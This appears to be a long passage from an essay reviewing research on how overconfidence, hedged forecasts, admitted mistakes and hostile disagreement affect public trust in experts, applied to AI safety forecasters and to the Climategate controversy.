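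By this account, an AI researcher with a long record should lose less trust after a bad forecast than a newcomer whom people believed only because he sounded certain. In the retraction studies, the most eminent co-authors lost hardly any citations, which fits this account. But participants in the experiments didn't know the witnesses and advisers, so the results can't show how much a reputation like Geoffrey Hinton's protects him.

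The effect also depends on whether experts state their confidence or only show it in their manner. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, compared people who stated their confidence with people who conveyed it through nonverbal cues such as posture or tone of voice. After a poor performance, participants thought worse of people who had stated their confidence than of cautious people. But they still thought better of people who had only shown confidence nonverbally than of cautious people, unless those cues were clearly tied to a claim that could be proved false. An expert who says in a commanding voice that AI "could" soon escape control may therefore gain trust by sounding confident without losing any if it doesn't happen.

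### Whether anyone finds out

The experimenters revealed the witnesses' mistakes. Sah and colleagues tested what happens when people have to discover mistakes themselves or have no way to.

In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from photographs with help from a fictional adviser. The adviser gave a ten-pound range for each person and said how likely it was to be right, averaging about 95% for confident advisers and about 30% for unconfident ones. For the first five photographs, the adviser was always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time. They later rated the adviser's credibility out of 5. Confident advisers scored higher than unconfident ones if they had been right (4.00 versus 3.67), but lower if they had been wrong (2.23 versus 2.84).

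The confident advisers who were wrong had missed five times in a row at about 95% confidence. A well-calibrated adviser would do that about three times in ten million, so one failed forecast should damage trust much less. The advisers then gave correct advice on five more photographs without stating any confidence. Participants gave less weight to advice from those who had been wrong earlier, but how confident those advisers had been made no significant difference, even though participants rated the confident ones lower.

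In the second study, the researchers split 377 participants into three groups. One group learned the adviser's results for free, and again gave the lowest ratings to advisers who had been confident and wrong. Another group learned nothing about the results, so they couldn't tell good advice from bad. They rated confident advisers higher than unconfident ones, by 3.54 to 3.20. On average, they moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate, but only 60% of the way towards an unconfident one's.

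People in the remaining group could check the adviser's next answer by giving up a lottery ticket, a small part of their possible winnings. The adviser's confidence made them less likely to check. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever did so, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one.

In these ratings, sounding sure raised an adviser's score by 0.34 points among people who never learned the results and lowered it by 0.59 points among people who learned that the adviser had been wrong. By a rough calculation, an adviser who is always wrong still gains on average by sounding sure unless more than 0.34 ÷ (0.34 + 0.59), or about 37%, of the audience finds out. The threshold for AI experts could be quite different, but many wrong predictions made on television must fall below it, since most viewers never hear about them again.

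### Forecasts nobody can check yet

Sah and colleagues mention the predictions of political candidates and management consultants as examples that are hard to assess because they are vague, hedged with conditions or too far in the future. Many warnings about AI have the same features. Hinton's forecast of AI smarter than people can't be proven wrong before 2043, and an expert who had named that year with complete certainty couldn't be proven wrong before then either. By the time such forecasts can be checked, few people may remember who made them.

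However, confident advisers earned more trust when participants could see that they had been right (a score of 4.41) than when participants couldn't tell (3.54). An expert on extinction can earn that extra trust only by also correctly predicting nearer events.

*AI 2027* is easier to check than most AI forecasts because its most famous date is in its title. Its critics and defenders also check each other's records. Steven Pinker reminded his readers that 2027 was weeks away, and Scott Alexander brought up Pinker's old doubts about AI progress. Readers of either man learn what the other got wrong without having to look it up. But neither has much reason to publicize the other's successes, so people who read only one of them will get a distorted record.

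Audiences differ in how they respond to confidence. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports four experiments in which adults marked down informants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, while children aged five and six did not. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective people regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The difference disappeared when the situation was fairly certain, but the future of AI is uncertain. If legislators' advisers are more reflective than the average television viewer, a bold forecast that wins over a television audience might make a worse impression on them, even before anyone knows whether it is right.

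### Giving a probability or a range

An expert who admits uncertainty risks less trust by being wrong, but might put the audience off immediately. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons tested this with 4,806 people in the eleven studies of *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). They separated how confident advisers sound from how certain they say the outcome is. In examples from Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), some advisers said "I am not sure" before picking the Chicago Cubs to win a baseball game, while others gave the Cubs a 57% chance.

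Participants thought less of advisers who said they were not sure, but not of advisers who gave a probability or a range of scores. When they had to choose between two advisers, most preferred the one who gave uncertain advice. The only uncertain wording they disliked was "probably" from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident.

In a second set of studies, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested whether people act on uncertain advice. The 17,615 participants made predictions for money, mostly about sport, and then saw somebody else's. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 points in a football game. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of 30 to 60 points. In eleven of the twelve studies, people who saw the range were more likely to follow the advice, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

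AI forecasters should therefore be able to say "a 20% chance by 2027" without sounding ignorant. But sports fans already know that games are unpredictable, and in most of the 2023 studies the advice came from a statistical model, not a person. A range of 30 to 60 points also rules out many outcomes, while an honest range for AGI that runs from next year to the end of the century gives people much less to act on and may impress them less.

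The results are similar for subjects more contentious than football. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes four experiments and a trial on the BBC News website, using texts on topics such as climate change and immigration. Gaertig and Simmons report that these experiments gave no evidence that a numerical range reduced trust in a scientific source. People's existing opinions affected whether they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty. If the same is true of AI, sceptics should be about as unlikely as believers to lose trust when experts give a range.

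Verbal hedges have had less consistent effects. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes an experiment in which words such as "estimated" and "around" did not affect trust in a number or its source. Participants may hardly have noticed them. "I am not sure" is more noticeable and draws attention to the speaker's ignorance, whereas a probability can reflect the fact that nobody could predict the outcome perfectly.

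Numerical ranges can also reduce trust. The same paper mentions a study in which giving a range for projected COVID-19 deaths lowered people's trust in scientists generally. Editors may also leave the range out. Newspapers treated 2027 as the prediction in *AI 2027*, even though its writers' median estimates were later.

### Admitting the mistake

In *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller and colleagues, 2021), participants judged a researcher who criticised his own earlier study to be more honest and better-intentioned than one who did not, and no less expert. If he also said he would work differently in future, they found him more credible and were more willing to read more about his research.

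In an earlier experiment, though, people thought less of a researcher's expertise after he used a blog post to take back a claim that had been too general. Altenmüller and her colleagues suggest that the kind of mistake a person admits to matters. The researcher in their experiment criticised his own study based on what he had since learned about methods, which made him look more knowledgeable than before. The blogger may have looked careless, and therefore likely to make similar mistakes again.

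AI experts have made both kinds of admission. Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly about radiologists, an admission close to the blogger's. When Eli Lifland corrected the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, he could point to something he now understood better. If forecasts work like research findings, a correction like Lifland's should reduce trust in the forecaster's ability less than an admission like Hinton's, and both should increase trust in the forecaster's integrity.

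These results seem to conflict with the experiments on the replication crisis, in which telling participants about psychology's reforms did not restore trust. One possible explanation is that people regain trust more readily in a person who apologizes and takes responsibility for his own work, as happened here, than in a whole discipline that changes its rules.

### Adding advice to the evidence

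Many AI safety experts say what governments should do as well as what they expect to happen. Scientists who give advice could lose trust without making any mistake, because they could look less like neutral experts and more like campaigners. Agley, Xiao and colleagues (2023) expected this loss of trust in their study, *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings*. They showed 1,526 American adults a social media post about research that found face masks could reduce the spread of COVID-19. For a randomly chosen half, the post added the scientists' recommendation that everyone in the United States should start wearing masks immediately.

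The recommendation made no difference to average trust in science and scientists, which was 3.72 out of 5 in both groups. Ratings of the scientist, the research and the post were also nearly the same. The recommendation seemed to raise liberals' trust in information from the post's author and lower conservatives', but this effect appeared on only one of five measures and was barely significant, so it may be a fluke.

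Participants saw a single post, for at least 30 seconds, in September 2022. By then most Americans had heard many scientists tell them to wear masks, so one more probably didn't surprise them much. The researchers wondered whether small effects might add up over many posts. A call to halt AI development worldwide, enforced with airstrikes if necessary, is also a far bigger demand than a call to wear a mask, and many people would be hearing it for the first time.

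*Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden did lower trust in scientists among Trump supporters, so people may tolerate advice on policy better than taking sides in an election. Experts who call for limits on AI could find it hard to separate the two. Bernie Sanders has proposed to ban superintelligence and the White House has attacked effective altruism, so even a technical recommendation may now sound partisan.

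Agley and colleagues asked about trust in science as a whole, whereas the experiments with witnesses and advisers measured only what people thought of the speaker. Those experiments give good reason to expect that Keller would have kept more of the legislator's trust if he had said 60% instead of "certainly". Researchers would need an experiment that measures trust in a speaker's colleagues to learn whether his colleagues would also have kept more of it.

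## Does open or hostile disagreement make people trust experts less?

Incivility, such as insults, contempt and personal attacks, may affect trust differently from disagreement on substance. The two can occur separately. Redwood Research politely doubted Anthropic's forecast, while the exchange between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander turned harsh even though they agreed on a good deal.

Chinn and Hart (2022) tested both open and hostile disagreement in one experiment, reported in *Can't You All Just Get Along?*. According to Van Witsen's *Scientists behaving badly*, they gave 1,995 Americans three news stories about recent research on uncontroversial subjects. Some participants read that a large majority of researchers agreed with the findings, and others read that different studies contradicted them. The rest read about the same contradiction, along with quotations from an outside scientist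 who called the research a "garbage study" and its authors idiots.

Participants trusted the scientists in the stories most when the scientists agreed, less when they disagreed politely, and least when the critic was insulting. This pattern held for both the researchers and the people commenting on their work, so researchers apparently lost trust because somebody else insulted them. Trust in science as a whole also fell when the stories reported disagreement, but rudeness didn't lower it further. Van Witsen writes that "there is no question that uncivil disagreement erodes trust in science", but the disagreement itself, rather than the incivility, seems to have lowered trust in science as a whole.

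If the same is true of AI safety, arguing politely would protect the experts involved but would still lower trust in their field. However, in the stories without a dispute, participants read that most researchers agreed, so some of the difference may come from agreement raising trust rather than disagreement lowering it.

### Disagreement compared with other kinds of doubt

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 68 experiments from 48 publications, with 38,947 participants. Each experiment compared a message that expressed uncertainty about science with one that did not. Gustafson and Rice counted an effect as negative if the uncertainty made people believe the message less, find it less credible or feel less willing to follow its advice.

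| Source of uncertainty | Publications reporting a negative effect | Publications reporting a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Experts or studies disagree | 17 | 0 |
| Something is still unknown | 7 | 6 |
| The estimate is a range or a probability | 0 | 7 |
| Future research could change the conclusion | 1 | 2 |

Disagreement did worst, but people's reactions may have been reasonable. Gustafson and Rice point out that it is the only kind of uncertainty that gives people direct evidence against a claim. Someone who learns that half the specialists reject a finding should believe it less, and can do so without finding the specialists less credible. The table counts belief and credibility together, so it can't separate these reactions. It also leaves out the many experiments that found no effect, and some of the studies were very small.

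Disagreement looks less harmful in a later analysis that averaged effect sizes across 43 articles, *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025). Disagreement lowered people's attitudes by only 0.12 standard deviations and had no clear effect on credibility, which is closer than attitudes to what Mayer and colleagues mean by trust. Ranges and other technical kinds of uncertainty lowered attitudes by 0.15, so disagreement no longer stood out as the worst kind. This evidence suggests that polite disagreement reduces trust in experts little or not at all on average, though it could still reduce trust a good deal in particular cases.

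The effect of disagreement may depend on the subject. Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, tested messages about climate change, the labelling of genetically modified food, and dangerous machinery on 2,247 Americans. Reports of disagreement about climate change had some negative effects, but reports about the other two subjects did not.

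The effect of expert disagreement also depends on whether people already trust scientists. In a 2014 experiment that Gustafson and Rice describe, Aklin and Urpelainen told people that 60%, 80% or 98% of experts agreed about an environmental policy. Higher agreement increased support for the policy among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among people who distrusted them, possibly because near-unanimity made the distrustful group suspect collusion. Parker Thayer and some other critics of AI safety already suspect collusion. Visible arguments between safety researchers might ease that suspicion, which a united front might strengthen.

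### Who is disagreeing

An objection from another specialist seems to damage trust more than one from an outsider. Van Antwerpen and colleagues ran three experiments, with 105 Australian psychology students, 110 people from 22 countries and 105 Australians recruited online. Each participant read 16 news items of about 50 words, based on real headlines from *Nature* and *Science*, in which a scientist reported a finding and another expert called it "debatable". The researchers varied whether the dissenter worked in the relevant field and whether they had a vested interest, such as a job at a company that the finding would hurt.

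Participants trusted the original scientist less when the dissenter worked in the relevant field than when the dissenter came from another field. The difference was 0.71 points out of 10 among the students, 0.52 in the international group and 0.50 among the other Australians. Participants also believed the finding less, by 0.30 to 0.65 points. In all three groups, only those who did well on tests of scientific knowledge or reasoning adjusted their trust according to the dissenter's field. Readers who would do less well on such tests may give a psychologist's opinion of AI about as much weight as a computer scientist's.

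All 16 items included a dissenter, so the experiments can compare kinds of dissent but can't show whether dissent itself reduces trust. Van Antwerpen and colleagues conclude that disagreement from experts can damage trust in scientists. Their results show only that trust was lower after disagreement from experts than after disagreement from somebody in the wrong field.

The dissenter's vested interest made little difference to trust in the original scientist. The students trusted the scientist 0.27 points more when the dissenter had something to gain, but the other two groups showed no clear effect. Participants in the third experiment also rated the dissenters, and rated those with a vested interest about a point lower. By analogy, telling people that Yann LeCun runs an AI company might lower their trust in LeCun without raising their trust in Geoffrey Hinton.

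Participants in that experiment rated even dissenters from the relevant field as less trustworthy than the scientists they criticised (5.52 versus 6.55). This may be because the articles described the scientist's finding but gave no reasons for the objection. Many objections on social media are just as short.

### Why people think experts disagree

Disagreement is a normal part of research, but the public may not see it that way. Sedona Chinn told The Badger Herald, a student newspaper in Wisconsin, that "debate is central to producing scientific knowledge", but that people often dislike basing decisions on information that is still in dispute. How much a dispute reduces trust may depend on what people think caused it.

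Dieckmann and Johnson (2019), in *Why do scientists disagree?*, asked 605 Americans to read about a real dispute over dark matter, marijuana or sea-level rise, and then rate 30 possible causes of scientific disagreements. The causes fell into three groups: scientists differ in their methods and competence, their interests and values affect their conclusions, or the subject is too complex and uncertain for a clear answer. A second survey of 373 people, about dietary salt and nanotechnology, found the same groups.

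These explanations have different consequences for trust as Mayer and colleagues define it. People who blame incompetence have reason to doubt experts' ability, while those who blame money or politics have reason to doubt experts' integrity. Those who think the problem is simply hard have no reason to fault the experts. In an earlier survey that Dieckmann and Johnson summarise, people with more education or higher cognitive ability tended to blame bias or the difficulty of the subject, while those with less blamed incompetence. Better-educated audiences are therefore not necessarily more forgiving, since suspecting bias is also a reason to distrust experts.

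Most people didn't settle on one explanation for why scientists disagree. In the first survey, all three kinds of explanation averaged between 3.1 and 3.5 on a scale where 3 meant "sometimes" and 4 meant "often". People who thought one kind was common tended to think the others were too. Those who thought scientists often disagree because they use different methods usually also thought they often disagree because some are less competent. An AI forecaster who says that a rival uses a different model may not mean it as criticism, but some of the public may take it that way.

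Existing attitudes predicted people's explanations for expert disagreement better than their knowledge of science did. In the dispute about salt, conservatives and people inclined to believe conspiracy theories tended to trust science less, and people who trusted science less were more likely to blame the dispute on interests and values. But all the traits that Dieckmann and Johnson measured together explained only 6% to 14% of the variation in answers about salt. They measured everything at once, so they can't tell whether seeing experts disagree makes people cynical. It seems at least as likely that already cynical people attribute any dispute to self-interest.

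Dieckmann and Johnson describe German experiments in which people were more likely to suspect scientists' motives if one side worked in industry and the other at a university. Many AI safety disputes have an AI company's employee on one side, which gives people a similar reason to suspect motives.

### When the argument turns nasty

Experts lose trust when they argue aggressively, even if the argument itself stays the same. In *Hot topics in science communication* (König and Jucks, 2019), people watched a video of a scientific debate. In one version, a scientist spoke neutrally. In the other, the scientist made the same kind of criticism but added aggressive words, such as "really dumb" before "methodological mistakes". Viewers rated the aggressive scientist as less competent, credible, sincere, benevolent and likeable.

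In *Keep Calm in Heated Debates* (2021), Tkotz, Kienhues and colleagues studied debates in which both sides are aggressive. They asked 222 German trainee teachers to imagine that their school was considering a computer program for learning vocabulary. The trainees read a newspaper article in which two educational scientists debated the evidence. The article had two versions with the same arguments, but where one said that a scientist "replied", the other said he "retorted aggressively".

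The trainees rated the two scientists together on a seven-point scale.

| What trainees rated | Neutral article | Uncivil article | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 5.06 | 4.79 | 0.27 |
| Integrity | 4.76 | 4.05 | 0.65 |
| Benevolence | 4.77 | 4.05 | 0.76 |

The hostility damaged the scientists' perceived integrity and benevolence much more than their perceived expertise. It also made trainees more likely to think the two men had a personal conflict, but no less likely to think the men were relying on different research.

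In the uncivil article, all the aggression came from the journalist's verbs and adverbs; the scientists didn't insult each other. A reporter who writes that one AI researcher "slammed" another may therefore reduce trust in both, even if they spoke politely.

Incivility hardly changed what the trainees thought of educational science. Those who read the uncivil article were just as willing to use the field's findings in class, just as favourable to the vocabulary program and about as confident that research could settle the question. The one clear difference was that they thought educational scientists were less inclined to consider all the evidence, including evidence against their own views. This mostly agrees with Chinn and Hart, who found that rudeness reduced trust in the scientists involved but not in science. But Tkotz and colleagues recruited only enough people to detect an effect of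 about half a standard deviation, so they could easily have missed a much smaller one, such as the spillover from *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden.

The target of an attack can lose trust too. Tkotz and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which questioning a scientist's motives hurt that scientist's credibility as much as criticising the evidence did. Personal attacks are therefore tempting, because they can work even if the attacker also loses trust. Researchers whom Thayer or Elon Musk accused of taking part in a "psy op" may likewise have lost some trust among people who never saw evidence for the accusation.

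### Rude but persuasive

Some evidence suggests that hostility makes little difference to whether people accept an argument. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* (Schmid and Werner, 2023) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,226 American adults. Preregistration means the researchers published their plans before collecting the data, which gave them less freedom to pick out favourable results.

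Participants read a conversation on an invented social media site. One user spread misinformation, and in most versions another user replied by explaining what was misleading and adding scientific facts. Each user wrote two comments. In the hostile versions, the comments contained swear words, direct insults and words in capital letters. The first three experiments were about a vaccine against a made-up disease, and the fourth was about genetically modified food. Before and after reading, participants gave their opinion of the vaccine or food and said whether they would take or buy it.

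The third and fourth experiments compared a neutral reply, a hostile reply and no reply. The table shows each reply's advantage over no reply, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Subject and measure | Neutral reply | Hostile reply |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine: attitude | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Vaccine: intention to get it | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| Modified food: attitude | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Modified food: intention to buy it | 8.1 | 8.2 |

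Hostile replies had most of the benefit of neutral ones, and none of the differences between the two columns was statistically significant. The first experiment found a clearer disadvantage for hostile replies, of about 0.2 standard deviations. Across all the experiments that compared them, hostility reduced a reply's effect on attitudes by 0.13 standard deviations and on intentions by 0.08, though the reduction for intentions could be due to chance. Schmid and Werner had decided in advance to treat anything below 0.2 as trivial. The reduction for intentions was clearly below that limit, but they could not quite rule out a reduction of about that size for attitudes.

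Hostility didn't do the people spreading misinformation much harm either. Their posts were only slightly less persuasive when they were rude.

Schmid and Werner also expected people to excuse a rude reply if the other side had been rude first, but they found no sign of this. An AI safety researcher who insults a critic can't count on readers to excuse the insult, even if the critic was rude first. Hostility also didn't work better on participants who were themselves verbally aggressive.

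Hostility had a much larger effect on what participants thought of the comments. They rated hostile replies as less competent by 0.80 standard deviations, and hostile misinformation by 0.95. These large effects appeared in every experiment.

### Why people can accept an argument from someone they distrust

Schmid and Werner's results are compatible with the other experiments, because persuading people is different from earning their trust. The replies in their experiments gave reasons and facts, which readers could weigh whatever they thought of the writer. If Keller had argued his case about power grids rudely but well, the legislator might have accepted his argument and still not wanted him to advise her committee.

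Even so, the loss of perceived competence may have made the replies somewhat less persuasive. Participants who thought a reply less competent also ended up less favourable to the vaccine or food. Schmid and Werner suggest that hostility may have advantages that make up for this, such as making a speaker seem authentic or showing how outrageous the other side's claim is, but they didn't measure those advantages.

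Persuasion should depend more on trust when a speaker gives no reasons. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate without reasons, so insulting doubters would probably have weakened it more than it weakened the replies in these experiments. The same goes for evaluations of AI models that outsiders can't repeat, because people have to take the results largely on trust.

Hostility harmed perceived competence a good deal in Schmid and Werner's experiments but little in the experiment with trainee teachers. This may be because the hostility in Schmid and Werner's experiments was harsher, with swearing and insults rather than the phrase "retorted aggressively", and came from ordinary social media users rather than scientists with doctorates. A doctorate may protect an expert's reputation for competence but not for good motives. Or it may make rudeness more shocking, as Schmid and Werner suggest could happen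 with doctors and health officials.

### Quarrels between people readers already know

The participants in these experiments saw each expert briefly and answered questions soon afterwards, but many people who followed Pinker and Alexander's exchange had been reading one of them for years. A long record may reduce the effect of one harsh letter, as it seems to reduce the effect of a mistake. Readers may even like an attack on someone they already dislike. Schmid and Werner mention that people might react differently if the person attacked is a friend, and that social media users who join in can become targets themselves, neither of which could happen in their experiments.

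Repeated hostility could make the harm larger or smaller. People may get used to rudeness, particularly on sites where they expect it. In Schmid and Werner's first experiment, participants found a rude reply to a polite post no more surprising than a rude reply to a rude one. But small losses of trust could also add up over months of quarrels, and people who first saw one dispute as an exception might come to think the whole field behaves this way. Chinn and Hart suspect that non-scientists judge science by its loudest debates, because most scientific disagreement happens out of their sight.

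Real disputes also mix tone with substance, which these experimenters deliberately separated. The experiments suggest that both can affect trust, but they do not show how much each contributes in any one dispute.

Hostility can also change who is willing to speak. Schmid and Werner cite a survey in which scientists who had received more personal attacks during the COVID-19 pandemic said the experience had affected their willingness to speak in public. In their own experiments, misinformation did the most harm when nobody answered it. If AI safety researchers react to abuse in the same way, the public will hear less from those who dislike fighting and may take the researchers who still speak as typical of the field.

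## What did Climategate do to trust in climate scientists?

In the experiments on mistakes and quarrels, people read a short text and gave their opinions minutes later. Climate scientists faced a real controversy. In November 2009 critics accused some of them of fraud, and two months later the world's main authority on climate change had to admit that it had published a baseless forecast. Pollsters had asked Americans a year earlier how much they trusted scientists on global warming, which allows a comparison of trust before and after the controversy.

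### The stolen emails

In November 2009, weeks before a UN climate summit in Copenhagen, someone broke into a server at the University of East Anglia in England and posted more than a thousand emails online. The emails came from the university's Climatic Research Unit, which keeps one of the main records of the world's temperature. Critics called the affair Climategate and said the emails proved that scientists had exaggerated global warming, suppressed research they disagreed with and conspired to delete messages that people had requested under freedom of information law.

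In the most quoted email, the unit's director, Phil Jones, wrote about using a "trick" to "hide the decline". Many people thought he was covering up a fall in temperatures. He was actually describing a graph of past temperatures estimated from tree rings. Some tree rings suggest cooling after about 1960, although thermometers show warming, and scientists had already discussed this problem in published papers. Jones had combined the tree-ring estimates with thermometer readings. The critics were wrong about what he was hiding, but the graph didn't show ordinary readers where it switched from one kind of data to the other.

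A House of Commons committee investigated first. According to UK Parliament's *Climate science 'must become more transparent'* (2010), the MPs found "no case to answer" on dishonesty, as far as they had been able to consider it, and accepted that "trick" was a colloquial word for a way of handling data. They said that refusing to share raw data and computer code, as Jones had, was common practice in climate science but should change. They also saw signs of a "culture of non-disclosure" and signs that people may have deleted information to keep it from sceptics, and they blamed much of this on the university.

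In July 2010 a review led by Muir Russell, a retired civil servant, reached much the same verdict. beSpacific's *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review July 2010* (2010) quotes its finding that the scientists' "rigour and honesty" were not in doubt, but that they and the university had shown "a consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness". Several other inquiries in Britain and the United States also found no fraud. Carbon Brief's *'Time to move on'* (2011) reported that by January 2011 the unit was hiring staff to put more than 20 years of data in one public place.

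### The Himalayan glaciers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body, tells governments what scientists know about the climate. One volume of its 2007 report put the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 at "very high" if the Earth kept warming at the current rate.

No research supported the date. The IPCC took it from a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF. That report relied on a 1999 magazine article based on an interview with the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain, whose own unpublished study gave no date. The next sentence in the IPCC volume also seems to misstate an older Russian estimate for glaciers worldwide, giving the year as 2035 instead of 2350. Graham Cogley, a Canadian geographer, helped expose the mistakes in December 2009.

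On 20 January 2010 the IPCC (2010) expressed regret for "the poor application of well-established IPCC procedures". It stood by the conclusion in its summary report that glaciers would keep losing mass throughout the century. That conclusion did not mention 2035.

This way for one person's mistake to hurt a field differs from the ones Tirole and the psychologists described. Outsiders didn't need to generalise from Hasnain to his colleagues, because his colleagues had adopted the claim without checking it and published it under all their names.

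The UN secretary-general and the IPCC's chair then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of the world's science academies, to review how the panel worked. In August 2010 the council called the assessment process successful overall, but said the IPCC had responded slowly and inadequately when people found errors. It found that one volume expressed high confidence in some statements with little evidence. It also mentioned complaints that the panel's leaders had publicly recommended policies when their job was only to inform policy, and asked for rules about who could speak for the IPCC.

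By mid-2012 the IPCC had adopted a procedure for handling suspected errors, a conflict-of-interest policy, new guidance on expressing uncertainty and a communications strategy. It had also set up an executive committee and limited its leaders to one term in each office. These changes were sensible, but it is unclear whether they restored any trust. In the experiments on the replication crisis, telling people about psychology's reforms did not restore trust.

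### Who lost trust

The best evidence on American opinion comes from *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012), which draws on surveys of 2,164 adults in autumn 2008 and another 1,001 around New Year 2010, about six weeks after the emails appeared. It also includes some results from May 2011.

| Share of Americans who | Autumn 2008 | New Year 2010 | May 2011 |
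|---|---|---|---|
| Thought global warming was happening | 71% | 57% | 64% |
| Thought people were mostly causing it | 57% | 47% | 47% |
| Were somewhat or very worried about it | 63% | 50% | 52% |
| Trusted scientists as a source of information about it | 83% | 74% | 76% |

Trust in scientists fell by nine points, less than belief in global warming or worry about it did. People still trusted scientists on the subject far more than they trusted television weather reporters (56%) or President Obama (51%).

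Only 29% of respondents said they had heard of the emails, and about a quarter had followed the story at least a little. Of those who had followed it, 53% said it made them trust climate scientists less, 43% said it made no difference and 5% said it made them trust the scientists more. So about 13% of all Americans reported losing trust because of the emails.

That many people could explain a nine-point fall only if most of them had trusted scientists beforehand, and many probably had not. Among people who followed the story, 80% of conservatives said they had lost trust, compared with 9% of liberals. The best predictor of losing trust was a strongly individualistic outlook, which usually goes with opposition to government regulation. Leiserowitz and his colleagues compare the emails to a Rorschach inkblot test, in which people see their own preoccupations.

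Fewer than 300 respondents had followed the story, so these percentages are approximate. Respondents also had to judge whether the news had changed their minds, and someone who had always distrusted climate scientists could easily have answered "much less trust" to express that distrust. Zhang avoided this problem by randomly choosing who read about *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden, and found the same political pattern.

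The emails may have mattered more to some American television meteorologists than to the public. Maibach (2011) concluded that Climategate undermined belief in global warming among these forecasters, and possibly their trust in climate scientists. Specialist audiences are more likely than the public to hear about a scandal.

### How long it lasted

*Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (Kelly, 2014) describes how William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith used Google searches to measure how long people stayed interested in Climategate. Searches for "climategate" halved about every six days and had fallen to 10% of their peak after 22 days. Interest in the golfer Tiger Woods's extramarital affair, which became news at about the same time, faded at the same rate. Searches for "global warming hoax" and similar phrases were more common in the year before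 the emails and the glacier error than in the year after.

Anderegg told Kelly that scientists believed these events had "permanently damaged public trust" and that this was "just not true", but search data can't prove that they were wrong. Anderegg and Goldsmith acknowledged that their data gave no insight into changes of opinion, as Carbon Brief's *What Google searches can and can't reveal about climate skepticism* pointed out. Someone who searches for "global warming hoax" may be looking for a rebuttal, and someone who has stopped trusting climate scientists has no reason to keep searching.

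Searches suggest that people forgot about the scandal within weeks, but surveys found that trust in scientists was still lower than before more than a year later. By May 2011, belief in global warming had recovered half of what it had lost, while trust in scientists had risen by only two points, which could be sampling error.

Because interest faded so quickly, it was also hard for the scientists to clear their names. The MPs reported more than four months after the emails came out and Russell more than seven, and by then few people were still paying attention except the scientists' most committed opponents. DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Still Tout Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On* (2014) describes research which found that sceptical blogs grew more interested in Climategate as the public lost interest.

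### What else was going on

Climategate can't have started the decline in belief, because Gallup and Pew had recorded a drop months before the emails came out. American unemployment rose from 6.6% in October 2008 to about 10%, and people who fear losing their jobs worry less about the climate. News coverage had also been shrinking since 2007. By 2009 the main American television networks were giving global warming about a fifth of its peak airtime, apart from a burst around the Copenhagen summit.

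The recession explains lower worry about global warming better than lower trust, since losing a job is no reason to think scientists are dishonest. But Americans were losing trust in other institutions too. Although no journalists' emails had leaked, trust in the mainstream news media as a source on global warming fell from 47% to 36% between the two surveys, DeSmog reported, a bigger drop than for scientists.

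Cold weather may have contributed. Leiserowitz and colleagues ran their second survey at the end of an unusually cold and snowy December. Pearce (2013), in *Weather 1, Climategate 0*, pointed to a study in which the temperature on the day of an interview and the day before helped predict whether people believed humans were changing the climate. The weather can't explain the whole decline either, because it began in the spring, and November 2009 was one of the warmest Novembers on record in the United States.

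Politics is harder to separate from the scandal. The House of Representatives passed a major climate bill in June 2009, and Republicans were fighting the new Democratic administration over that and much else. A conservative who distrusted climate scientists by the end of the year might have been reacting to the emails, to the bill or to what Republican politicians said about both. Leiserowitz and colleagues thought the emails "deepened and perhaps solidified" a decline with several causes. Their evidence supports that, but it doesn't show how much of the nine-point decline the emails caused.

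### Trust in climate scientists now

*Gaps in public trust between scientists and climate scientists* (Ghasemi, Cologna and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2022–2023 survey of nearly 70,000 people in 68 countries. In a summary on Changemakr, members of the team report that trust averaged 3.5 out of 5 for climate scientists and 3.6 for scientists in general. Trust in climate scientists was significantly lower in 43 countries and higher in six, including China and Germany.

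The difference between trust in scientists generally and trust in climate scientists is small, and may partly come from the different questions used to measure each. People answered 12 questions about scientists' competence, honesty, goodwill and openness, but only one about how much they trusted climate scientists.

People in the United States, Canada and Australia searched most for "climategate", but the gap in trust between climate scientists and other scientists tends to be smaller in North America, Europe and Oceania than in parts of Latin America and Africa. If the emails had done lasting harm to trust in climate scientists in particular, the gap should be wide where people heard most about the emails. However, nobody ran the same survey before 2009, and countries differ in many other ways.

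In a separate study of 26 countries, people on the right trusted climate scientists less than people on the left, and the gap was especially large in wealthy democracies and English-speaking countries, according to Columbia University's *Global Study Finds Trust of Climate Scientists Split Across Political Spectrum*. Overall trust ranged from 58% in North America to 84% in South Asia.

Recent American polls show that this divide extends beyond climate. *The surprising truth about trust in science* (Pearson, 2026) reports Pew Research Center figures on whether people have confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. From 2020 to 2025, the share who had this confidence fell from 85% to 65% among Republicans and people who lean Republican, and from 91% to 90% among Democrats.

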